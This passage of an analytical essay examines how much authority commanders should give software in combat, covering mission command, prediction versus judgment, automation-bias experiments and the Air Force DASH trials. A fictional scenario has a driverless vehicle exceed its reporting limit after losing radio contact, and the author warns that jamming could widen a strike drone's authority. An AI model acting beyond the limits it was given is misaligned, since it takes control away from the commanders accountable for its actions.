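2. Software works out which units it can still reach, and the commander chooses which of them to make available.
3. Each unit returns a "bid" that reflects how well it could do a task, given its position and equipment. The software combines the bids into courses of action, much as a ride-hailing service matches drivers to passengers.
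4. The commander picks a course of action, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.

The aim is to make decisions faster while confusing the enemy with many small, changeable groups of units. A person still sets the tasks and approves the plan. Clark and colleagues contrast this with a system that would choose its own tasks, write its own orders and approve its own plan, which they class as general AI.

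Choosing from a machine's list can become a formality. In wargames run by Clark and colleagues, players tended to accept the software's proposals without much question. Those who rejected a proposal could change the tasks but not write their own plan. Clark and colleagues attribute this easy acceptance to the game's very simplified software, which gave players little to analyse. They expect commanders to examine proposals closely at first and to accept them more readily as the software's record of success grows. Later, the software might issue the orders itself. A good record would justify some of that trust, but it would cover only past situations, and the commander's review matters most in new ones.

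The concept aims to confuse the enemy. Clark and colleagues expect an enemy who cannot read American movements to be easier to deter, but that enemy might also mistake a limited operation for the start of a larger one. NUPI (2022), a Norwegian research institute, describes the concept as speculative and discusses technical problems, deterrence and the danger of escalation.

Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, would give machines the tasks that people do too slowly. Machines would sense, interpret and act continuously within limits set by a person, who would take back direct control at the moment of decision. They accept that a machine could keep up better at that moment too, but refuse to give up human accountability for the use of force. This sits uneasily with their argument that information becomes outdated while people deliberate.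 A human decision point keeps some of that delay, although machines that update the picture until the last moment would reduce the harm. Their arrangement suits their subject, cognitive warfare (a contest over how people think and behave), better than a missile engagement with ten seconds left.

### Whether software can interpret intent

All these divisions of labour depend on software that does what the commander meant. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that it can do so well enough for a commander to treat a machine as a kind of subordinate. They reject "meaningful human control", under which an operator can watch a system and intervene, because it slows the machine and relies on radio links that an enemy can cut. Under their alternative, the commander gives the machine its purpose and limits and lets it choose the method. They revise a 2020 assessment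 by Bunker of which principles of mission command apply to machines:

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting risk | Applies | Applies |
| Following the commander's intent | Applies in part | Applies |
| Carrying out mission orders | Applies in part | Applies |
| Using initiative with discipline | Applies in part | Applies within set bounds |
| Sharing an understanding of the problem | Applies in part | Applies, as a working model of the mission |
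| Trust in both directions | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A fictional rescue scenario, rather than a trial, supports the revised answers. A commander sends a driverless vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to surgery, tells it to prioritize concealment over speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves when the news arrives.

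Like the lieutenant at the bridge, the vehicle puts the purpose of the order above its wording, and in the story this works. But the vehicle gained authority because its radio failed. If a strike drone followed the same rule, an enemy could widen the drone's authority by jamming it. When the task is an attack, losing contact should probably narrow what the machine may do, even if the mission sometimes fails as a result.

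Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but have not measured or even defined a machine's understanding. Good behaviour does not prove that a machine understands. In their example, a supply vehicle stays near the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might take this for loyalty when the cause is a quirk in how the software weights familiar data. They propose training commanders with the machine beforehand and certifying it for a limited set of missions. Human subordinates also misread orders, so a useful test would give trained officers and software the same orders, then put both in situations the orders did not cover.

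### Prediction and judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) uses economics to separate prediction, which fills in missing information from data, from judgment, which sets the value of each possible outcome. Software might predict where the brigade will cross, but someone has to decide how much the bridge is worth afterwards. In the loss formula, the chance that a track is hostile is a prediction, while how bad a missed threat or a wrongful firing would be is a judgment.

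Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheap prediction to raise the demand for judgment in the same way. Each new prediction needs someone to decide what follows from it. Machines can take over where a commander can specify that in advance and the data are good:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Automation works well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
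| Difficult judgments | People work with machines (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

In war, data tend to be poor and judgments difficult. An enemy can make both worse by feeding the software false data, changing tactics so that the software's predictions no longer apply, or dividing the people and allies who have to agree on aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, conclude that reliance on AI will make people more important in war. They expect uncertainty and organisational friction, while others expect quick robotic victories.

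They also expect decisions to concentrate at the top if a commander can write the judgment down once and apply it to thousands of cases, and junior personnel to make more of the decisions if each case needs fresh judgment. But Matei and Reed warn that software showing a general every platoon may tempt the general to direct them all.

According to *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, a paper on the theory behind the economic argument, prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. In war, if nobody can work out whether striking a certain kind of target would help or harm, identifying more such targets is of little use. In complex situations, the effect of better prediction on judgment depends heavily on whether it allows automation. Better AI might therefore neither make the hardest military judgments easier nor increase their use.

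It also does not follow that a person should decide each case. A commander can often define the aim of missile defence in advance, but the data may be poor, and Goldfarb and Lindsay call automation risky under those conditions. However, a person with ten seconds to decide has the same poor data and no time to weigh values, so most of the judgment lies with whoever wrote the limits. The best reply is that written limits fit the situations their writers imagined, so someone has to notice when the situation has changed and have the authority to act. The people who noticed during the Gettysburg shootdown lacked that authority.

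Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that recent advances in AI came from better prediction, not from progress toward automating the human mind. Language models have since begun to draft courses of action that include priorities and trade-offs, so it is less clear that software cannot exercise judgment. Whose values should count is a separate question. A model can propose how much a bridge is worth, but someone with command authority has to adopt that value before it can guide an order.

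### Whether people can keep their authority

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, doubt that people can keep up even if they have something valuable to add. Their paper *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* illustrates this with a scene from the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they hide chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster.

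Simple arithmetic shows how such a backlog forms. If software proposes a target every 10 seconds and an officer needs 20 seconds to check each one, 30 proposals are waiting after ten minutes, and the next has to wait another ten. Hill and Gerras expect officers to cope in three ways:

- They approve proposals in bundles. If an officer approves ten at a time in 20 seconds, each gets two seconds, and the human is on the loop at best.
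- They defer to the software. An Israeli user of Lavender, a system for selecting bombing targets in Gaza, described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human".
- They change the settings without permission, for example so that fewer decisions need approval.

Each fix relieves one officer but can cause problems elsewhere, because other parts of the system rely on that officer's decisions. The military can keep claiming that a human is in the loop. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, and suggest that a machine built to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using a decision aid.

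Their case rests on psychological theory and the accounts of Lavender's users, and the one experiment they describe was about hiring. They also treat the pace of review as fixed, though a commander could add officers, have the software discard weak proposals, or launch fewer strikes. They reply that help is hard to find when everyone is overloaded and that people will have less control over how much time they have. This is convincing when missiles are arriving, but much less so in a bombing campaign where the attacker sets the pace. If a 20-second check adds nothing, removing it saves time but doesn't correct any of the machine's mistakes.

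Habit could also reverse the roles of person and machine, even without time pressure. Sparrow and Henschke, as summarised by Matei and Reed, warn that people may trust reliable AI so much that it commands human teams in practice. Soldiers may resist this. Hepworth and colleagues report a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed machines ("centaurs") than in teams where machines directed humans ("minotaurs"). But cadets who would refuse to serve under a machine may still, as leaders, follow its advice every time and so never use their right to decide.

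### What each position predicts

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed forces delegation | Between similar forces, the side that drops human approval wins more often, especially where deciding takes most of the time | Approval accounts for little of the delay, or the faster side's mistakes cancel its advantage |
| Humans command, machines control | Staffs with software plan faster without losing quality, and commanders reject plans that miss their intent | Commanders accept flawed plans, or software follows the wording of orders in situations where officers would follow the purpose |
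| Prediction is not judgment | Machines do well with good data and clear aims, then get worse when the enemy adapts or the aims are in dispute | Machines keep their accuracy in unfamiliar situations, or militaries need fewer skilled people without losing performance |
| Human primacy is unstable | As proposals arrive faster, people check less and approve more of the machine's errors | People still catch errors at high rates of work, or commanders slow the flow when checks begin to fail |

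A finding that officers approve nearly everything a machine proposes would support Hill and Gerras's concern and weaken the case for human command with machine control. It would support giving the machine authority only if the machine's proposals were usually right. A high approval rate alone cannot show that they were, so an experiment has to include some wrong proposals and count how many of them people reject.

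## Experiments on people deciding with automated advice under time pressure

The number of wrong proposals that people reject means little unless we also know how often the same people would have been right without a proposal. Research on experienced commanders provides part of that baseline, and it suggests that people decide better than the image of an overloaded officer would imply.

### How experts decide without advice

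In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues examined more than 30 difficult incidents with the fire commanders who had handled them. The commanders had made over 80% of their decisions in less than a minute. The researchers expected them to have weighed at least two options against each other, but the commanders reported comparing none. Klein (1997), in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, sets out what they did instead as the recognition-primed decision model:

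1. The commander recognises the situation as one of a familiar kind, and a usual response comes to mind with it.
2. If something does not fit, the commander looks for an explanation, either by matching features to known patterns or by building a story that accounts for the facts.
3. If the response needs checking, the commander imagines carrying it out and looks for what would go wrong.
4. The commander then acts, repairs the plan, or turns to the next most typical response.

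The aim is to find the first option that works, not the best one.

Naval officers describe their decisions in much the same way. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced people from Aegis ships about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were about what was happening and not about what to do. In a 1996 analysis that Klein summarises, Kaempf and three co-authors classified 103 such diagnoses and 78 choices of action:

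| What the officers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis by matching features | 87% |
| Diagnosis by building a story | 12% |
| Action chosen without deliberate evaluation | 78% |
| Action checked by imagining it | 18% |
| Action chosen by comparing options | 4% |

Both publications report a count of 103, which suggests that they draw on the same interviews and are probably one piece of evidence. Stories were rare, but in several incidents they were the key part of the decision. One story explained an unidentified aircraft's erratic course by supposing that it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier.

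These counts describe how officers remember deciding, not how often they were wrong. An officer who fired on the wrong aircraft might describe the same feeling of recognition. Chess gives a better test, because stronger players can grade each move. Klein and colleagues showed four positions to 16 players and recorded the first move each thought of. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) worth playing, but 41 of the players' 64 first ideas (64%) were among those 20.

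An earlier chess study found that time pressure harmed experts' play less than club players'. It compared ordinary tournament games, with about 2.6 minutes per move, to blitz games, with about six seconds. Mid-level (class B) club players blundered on 11% of moves in tournament games and 25% in blitz, while the experts' rate stayed at 7 or 8%. In the loss formula, a deadline may therefore raise a novice's error rates but leave an expert's almost unchanged. Chess is a favourable case for expertise, though, because nothing on the board is hidden and players soon find out when a move was bad.

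In one experiment, Driskell, Salas and Hall taught experienced naval officers to scan every relevant item in order and review it all before deciding. According to Klein, the trained officers did worse than officers who looked only at what they needed, in any order. A checklist meant to make a practised crew more careful may therefore worsen its decisions, at least when time is short. Klein recommends formal comparison of options for novices, for people with ample time, and for problems that need a lot of computation. Those conditions fit staff planning better than a missile engagement.

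### When a feeling of recognition is reliable

Klein spent much of his career studying experts who were right, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his studying people who were confident but wrong. When they looked for where they disagreed, they found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. The person's confidence is a poor guide to that quality. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do, but the school's results showed that his assessments had almost no value.

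A warship's operations room meets these conditions for only some tracks. Riley, on Gloucester, could learn what a returning jet looks like because each landing confirmed that he had read the track correctly. He had no such chance to learn what an incoming missile looks like, so what he noticed was probably a departure from the familiar pattern. An operator with this kind of expertise can tell that a track is odd but not what it is, since a damaged jet or an airliner off its route would also look odd.

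Unlike people, statistical formulas give the same answer to the same inputs every time, an advantage that has little to do with knowledge. Kahneman and Klein recount a 1970 study by Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test scores. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's past diagnoses, so the formula contained only what that clinician had put there. On new patients, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

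This is a strong argument for software wherever similar cases recur, but it is harder to apply to missile defence. Goldberg could check his formulas against 861 patients who had already been given one of two diagnoses on other evidence. No navy has comparable records of real missile attacks on its ships. A formula based on an officer's judgments of simulated missiles would be more consistent than the officer, but like the officer's judgments, it would not account for whatever the simulation left out.

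Klein also warns that information technology can deprive experts of the information they rely on. His list of obstacles includes too much data, data that software has processed before the expert sees it, and displays that hide the larger picture. Riley's cue was the moment at which a blip came out of the clutter. A system that removed the clutter and showed a clean symbol might also have removed the cue that made him uneasy.

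### Measuring automation bias

Researchers usually measure automation bias by putting deliberate errors in the advice and counting how often people adopt them. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) used this measure with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images under varying time pressure.

Counting the errors people make after wrong advice overstates automation bias, because they would have made some of those errors anyway. Suppose people misjudge 15% of tracks without advice and 50% of similar tracks when the software gives a wrong answer. The advice then accounts for 35 percentage points, and the difficulty of the task accounts for the other 15. If an experiment has no condition without advice, researchers can still compare people's accuracy after right and wrong advice. The two figures would be the same if people ignored the software, so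 the gap measures how far the advice moved their answers.

Most of the experiments below gave participants a recommendation every time, so they cannot measure how far people trust that nothing is wrong when a machine gives no alarm. That trust matters for a supervisor on the loop, who mostly waits for an alarm.

In a laboratory experiment that compared three aids for supervising a technical process, operators showed complacency and automation bias at every degree of automation. Those with the most automated aid also did worse when they had to go back to working by hand. Limiting a machine to recommendations therefore does not free a navy from automation bias.

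### Two and a half seconds

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a last-second engagement. The British team was funded by the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, and one co-author came from the laboratory. Seventeen participants, with an average age of 24, wore virtual-reality headsets showing the view from a drone flying over dim countryside. As an object came into view, a marker appeared over it, which turned red if the software classified the object as a target and blue if it did not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target".

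In some blocks of trials the software answered at once and was right 78% of the time. In others it took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. The participants' accuracy was:

| | Instant advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Gap | 36.9 points | 29.2 points |

The researchers had told participants that the software was imperfect and that they should make their own final judgment, but wrong advice still influenced a large share of their answers. Baker and colleagues call the response to instant advice "blind compliance". That overstates the result, because participants rejected about half of the wrong advice, and people complying blindly would have followed nearly all of it.

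It is less clear why delayed advice did less damage, because speed and reliability changed together and the comparison cannot fully separate them. But people would normally be expected to rely more on an adviser that is right 90% of the time, and here they relied on it less, which suggests that the timing mattered. Baker and colleagues think that the delay let people form their own impression first. A simpler explanation is that some had already pressed the button. If the marker kept to the same schedule in both conditions, advice that took 1.6 seconds arrived with less than a second left. The 61.1% figure also rests on few cases, since each person received wrong advice in only about 15 of the 150 trials in that condition.

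The same team simulated groups by combining the recorded answers of up to eight participants, weighted by response time. After wrong advice, groups of eight reached 74% accuracy with the instant software and 100% with the delayed software. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to correlated errors, arguing that instant advice misled everyone in the same way, so adding people helped less. An officer and a machine that rely on the same radar face the same danger. But correlated errors don't fully explain the results. Eight independent voters who are each right 61.1% of the time reach only about 73% accuracy by simple majority, with ties split evenly, and at 50.2% they stay near 50%. Both simulated groups did far better, so the weighting rule or large differences between participants must have contributed.

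The team also recorded brain activity, and adding it to the recorded answers raised the result for simulated groups of eight under instant advice from 74% to 82%. The paper's confidence in the group results is based on more than 11.7 million simulated decisions, but all of them come from the same 17 people, who never worked together. The paper also describes the workload inconsistently, as fixed at a high level in one place and as alternating between low and high in another. The individual accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the other results.

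### More pressure, more reliance

Baker and colleagues gave everyone the same deadline, so their results do not show what effect the deadline had. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied the deadline. Participants played doctors who used a short set of rules to prescribe medicine for sick aliens. Some got no help, some saw a recommendation and its explanation before deciding, some saw them only after giving a first answer, and some got a mixture.

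In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with a countdown for each puzzle or without one. Under time pressure, those who saw the recommendation first were quicker and followed wrong advice more than those in the other arrangements. That difference did not appear without time pressure. The first experiment, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks, gave mixed results. People's behaviour changed when time pressure was first introduced, but then stayed much the same after the timer was removed. If this holds for crews, habits formed in an emergency might persist on a quiet watch, when there is time to check.

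Swaroop and colleagues explain the effect as anchoring. People start from the first figure or answer they see and adjust away from it as they think. A deadline cuts the adjustment short, so their final answer stays closer to the first one. If this explanation is right, people should look at the problem before they see the advice.

Experiments with X-ray images partly support that prediction. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. When the automated advice came before inspection, the shorter time worsened performance both with and without the aid. When the advice came after inspection, the shorter time worsened performance only without the aid. However, Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which time pressure sometimes raised and sometimes lowered reliance on advice given second, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

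Recording their own reading of a track before the software shows one takes operators time. In the earlier example, a crew facing the slow missile has 60 seconds and could do this. Against the fast missile it has ten seconds, and an operator who spends six of them forming an opinion may not reach the decision at all. A ship could still use the method for tracks at long range and drop it as they approach.

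Some people are also consistently more prone than others to follow wrong advice. In both of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, how often a person followed it in the first half predicted how often they did so in the second. A navy could use this result to select or train watch officers by giving candidates some false recommendations and recording how they respond. Personality tests would help much less, since they correlated only marginally with overreliance.

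Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough either. In a non-combat experiment with a decision-support dashboard, people told about possible errors in the system checked its output more thoroughly, but people told about their own responsibility did not. Military rules rely heavily on the message about responsibility, because they name the officer who answers for the decision. This result suggests that the officer also needs to know how the software tends to fail.

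### Whether the pair beats the machine alone

An adviser that misleads people half the time when it is wrong can still be worth having, because most of its advice may be right. The fair comparison is between the person and machine together and whichever of them does better alone. For a choice between two answers the arithmetic is short. Let a be the share of cases in which the machine is right, k the chance that the person keeps right advice, and r the chance that the person rejects wrong advice. Together they are right in this share of cases:

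a·k + (1 − a)·r

The person improves on the machine only if the machine's errors they correct, (1 − a)·r, outnumber the new errors they introduce, a·(1 − k). Putting in the figures from Baker and colleagues gives, per 100 objects:

| | Instant advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers by the software alone | 78 | 90 |
| Its errors that the person corrected | 11 | 6 |
| New errors by the person | 10 | 9 |
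| Right answers together | 79 | 87 |

With the weaker software, the person made almost no difference to the total. With the better software, the person made the result worse, even though they were better at spotting its mistakes, because there were fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to change wrongly. Some of the new errors may have been late answers, since the experiment counted anything after 2.5 seconds as a miss. Nobody did the task without software, so it is unclear from these figures whether the pair did better than a person would have alone.

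The effect grows as the software becomes more accurate. If software is right 99% of the time and a person rejects 60% of its wrong answers, the person has to keep more than 99.3% of its right answers to avoid lowering overall accuracy. Someone who keeps 95% of them lowers it from 99% to about 95%.

In the X-ray experiments too, people working with the automation mostly did worse than the automation alone. Swaroop and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that human-AI teams are usually less accurate than the AI by itself. In their own data, however, participants who did not tend to follow wrong advice were more accurate with help than either unaided people or the AI, while those who did tend to follow it were not. The analysis was exploratory and covered only people who saw a mixture of advice types, but it suggests that some people can be more accurate with an AI than either would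 be alone, even if the average team is not.

These results don't settle who should hold authority over a weapon. Experiments that report only one accuracy figure omit the rate of each kind of error, which the loss formula needs. If the 11 errors a person corrects are wrongful firings at airliners, and the ten they introduce are missed drones that a second weapon can still stop, the person prevents far more harm than a net gain of one correct answer in a hundred suggests.

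### Two advisers and a late result

In the tasks so far, people receive one piece of advice about one object. A commander usually makes a series of linked decisions and learns only later how they turned out. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, built a naval game to study this and analysed the play of 26 video game players. Each commanded a carrier group with five aircraft. Every minute, one software adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's carrier. The player had 30 seconds to decide while the game continued. Each person played six games of up to seven minutes.

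The score depended mostly on the timing of the defence. Sending defenders late and a few at a time worked best, but the defence adviser favoured sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They made this switch much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser and changed the decision that mattered less.

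The researchers infer blame from changes in the players' behaviour. But as they note, a player might hold back the attack to keep aircraft for defence, without any view about which adviser was at fault. Every version of the game had the 30-second limit, so the study cannot show that haste caused the mistake. It does show that players did not learn from the results which part of the plan to change.

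Parakh and Feigh used well-trained software advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games, where scores were better. A player who trusted an adviser more after winning would therefore have learned to trust the worse software. Officers could make the same mistake outside the laboratory if a system looks good because its first opponents were weak. To judge a system's advice by its record of wins, they would need to account for the difficulty of each case.

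Delayed feedback also makes intuition less reliable. Fire commanders see within minutes whether a fire is receding, but someone who allocates aircraft across a region may wait hours for a result that depends on several subordinates, two pieces of software and what the enemy does.

### Officers with a better display

After the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy began a research programme on tactical decisions under stress. Its experiments are old, but they used the people whom the question concerns. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, describe what went wrong when experienced officers worked through crowded, ambiguous scenarios with the Navy's existing displays:

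- They confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033.
- They remembered a descending aircraft as a climbing one.
- They kept their first assessment of a track after new information had contradicted it.

A computer can prevent memory errors, such as misremembering whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, without making any decisions itself. The team therefore built displays that would leave the decisions to the officers. One panel replayed a track's height and distance over time. Another showed which planned responses were due and which the crew had already made. A third listed the evidence for and against the current view of a track, along with the assumptions that view required. For example, if calling an aircraft a threat meant assuming that it carried a weapon, the officer could send a friendly aircraft to check.

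Eight expert teams, each built around a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, ran two scenarios with the new displays and two without. With the displays, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats, and needed fewer messages to clarify the situation. The sample was small, and the simulator was of medium fidelity. After Vincennes, a navy also needs to know how often the teams would have acted against aircraft that posed no threat, which the number of defensive actions against imminent threats does not measure.

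The officers disliked one panel, which used coloured squares to show how well a track matched the template of a known threat. It was the closest thing in the system to a classifier's verdict. They did not use it as its designers had intended, and the team dropped it from the next version. The panel may simply have been a poor one, but it also helped with feature matching, which the officers already used for 87% of their diagnoses and did better than any other part of the work. The panels that served as memory aids, by contrast, helped with something the officers did poorly.

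These displays changed what the teams did without proposing a shot, so there is another option besides having an officer approve or veto a machine's proposal. The displays would not help in a ten-second engagement if the officer had no time to read them. With a minute left, they may help more than a recommendation, because the officer can use a list of missing evidence to decide what to check but has to resist a false recommendation.

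### Who took part

Few of the participants in this research resemble a watch team. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments published up to April 2025. Only seven fell into a group that combined aviation, military and space applications. Their tasks were:

- landing a spacecraft in a game
- maintaining a spaceship
- landing an airliner in an emergency
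- teaching a drone to manoeuvre
- taking reconnaissance photographs (two studies)
- searching for and destroying targets in the commercial video game Arma III

Of the seven, only the search-and-destroy game had the goal of eliminating targets, and none was about air defence. Games made up a larger group, with ten studies, and the most common role for the human was to accept or reject a recommendation. The review somewhat undercounts relevant research because it included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. It therefore omits the Navy's display experiment, which its researchers called decision support.

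Differences between students and officers could bias the results in either direction. A student who has practised for a few minutes has not learned the patterns needed to judge the software's answer, so students may follow wrong advice more often than officers would. But an officer who has used the same system for years without an accident may have stopped checking it, which a 150-minute experiment cannot reproduce. The chess results suggest that expertise protects against haste, but they do not show whether experts are better at rejecting bad advice.

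The stakes in these experiments were also lower than in combat. Participants in the naval game earned between $15 and $25 depending on how they played. No participant could die from a missed threat or would have to live with having shot down an airliner. Fear might make people cling to the machine's answer or refuse to act on it. The laboratory tasks also present a decision every few seconds or minutes, while officers on real watches can go weeks with nothing to fire at. Boredom before a sudden attack may affect an officer more than the deadline does.

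Surveying military people avoids the problem of relying on students, but the cadets in Lushenko and Sparrow's study only stated a preference, which does not show how many false recommendations they would catch. Kahneman's experience assessing officer candidates is a reason for caution, since his confidence in his assessments was unrelated to their accuracy. Officers who report being wary of AI in a survey might still follow its advice when they have two and a half seconds to decide.

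Most of the experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed, 34 in all, had one human and one AI. Some had several people with one AI, or one person with several AIs. None had several people with several AIs, which is normal in a carrier group whose ships, aircraft and headquarters all run their own software.

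## Trials and simulations that compare AI with military staff

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which test working military crews teamed with software. More recent trials have used several pieces of software at once. The participants are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets. Over about two weeks, software developers work beside them, write tools for them and test the tools in simulated combat.

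The Air Force breaks command and control down into 52 separate choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each of the first three trials dealt with one of them. Suppose a crew has found an enemy radar:

1. In DASH 1, the software proposed what to do about such an object. Jamming, bombing and avoiding the radar may all be possible, but the crew's orders may rule some of them out.
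2. In DASH 2, it proposed which weapon or unit should do the job.
3. In DASH 3, it built a whole course of action around that choice, adding tankers, reconnaissance and other support at the right times.

All of these tools are decision-support systems, and none had authority to engage targets. The crews' tasks take minutes, so the results are relevant to strikes against moving targets and to replanning, but much less relevant to defending against a missile ten seconds away.

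### Speed and errors in the first two trials

Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote software for US and Canadian battle managers in DASH 1. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official account, describes a before-and-after comparison. The crews first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. The Air Force's initial analysis found that:

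- crews with software took a seventh of the time to decide, on average
- the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone
- it produced three times as many valid solutions
- it made errors about as often as people did

The first result describes people and software working together, while the other three describe the software's own output. They do not show how many of its errors the crews caught. Every crew completed its first scenario without the software, so practice could explain part of the seven-fold gain, though it is unlikely to explain all of it. The Air Force could have separated the two effects by having half the crews start with the software.

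Software that gives more answers than a crew at the same error rate also makes more errors. If a crew gives 30 answers and 10% are wrong, someone has to find three bad ones. Software that gives 90 answers at that rate produces 54 more good answers than the crew, but someone has to find nine bad ones.

DASH 2 followed in July 2025, with six companies and one Air Force team. For each order that reached the battle managers, the software ranked the available weapons and units and often gave reasons. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the tools answered in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

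Officials have given very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team leading the trials, told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, of the same team, said that people took about 16 minutes to write three courses of action and the software took about eight seconds to write ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference from those numbers.

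None of these figures separately counts the time a person needs to check the software's plans. The table below uses Claude's numbers and assumes that an officer needs one minute to check each machine-made plan, while people check their own plans as they write them:

| What the comparison counts | People | Software | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per plan | 5 min 20 s | 0.8 s | 400 times |
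| Time for the whole set | 16 min | 8 s | 120 times |
| Whole set, with a check of all ten | 16 min | 10 min 8 s | 1.6 times |
| Whole set, with a check of the top three | 16 min | 3 min 8 s | 5 times |

The one minute allowed for checking is an invented figure, but any realistic figure would lead to the same conclusion. Once software drafts a plan in seconds, human checking takes up nearly all the remaining time, so even faster software would save almost none.

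### Errors that look like good plans

Claude also said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he told reporters that the software could, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. Anyone would reject a plan that sent tanks on an air mission, but a plan with the wrong sensor looks like a good one. Breaking Defense points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

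Claude blamed the two-week schedule and expected later versions to include such factors. That is plausible for weather, which programmers know about and can add, but less reassuring for factors that nobody has thought to list.

His account and the official finding that the software was as accurate as people can both be true if people's plans failed about as often as the software's. People and software may also fail in different ways, which would make a human check more useful. For example, a battle manager who knows how cloud affects an infrared weapon can catch the software's mistake, and the software can supply a fact that the battle manager has forgotten.

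Officers are less able to check software's plans when these go beyond their own field. The DASH 2 simulations included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the same job without putting the aircraft in danger, and that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Software is therefore most useful in the fields its user knows least about, where the user is also least able to tell whether its proposal would work.

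Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, would begin with narrow uses of AI. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he says people still have a fairly good idea of what the result should look like in such cases and can check the software's work. This is a sensible way to limit mistakes, but it gives up many of the unfamiliar options that Mucheberger found valuable.

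A long list of solutions makes checking even harder. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for each problem. In practice officers will look at the top few, so the ranking matters more than the number of options. About 70% of one company's recommendations in DASH 2 were valid. If its errors had been independent, at least one of any three recommendations would have been valid about 97% of the time.

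The tool's errors were probably related. Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised its validity from about 70% to more than 90%, so at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations shared one cause. If that cause affects a particular problem, the top three recommendations may all be invalid, in which case even a careful officer will choose a bad one. Commanders need to know how often the top three include a valid recommendation, but the reports on DASH 2 give only overall accuracy.

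### The best tool against the average crew

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools to write courses of action, and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kind of problem. They had to plan air strikes, move aircraft whose base was damaged, investigate a strange radio signal and protect a drifting Navy ship.

In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the software could produce a course of action in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard.

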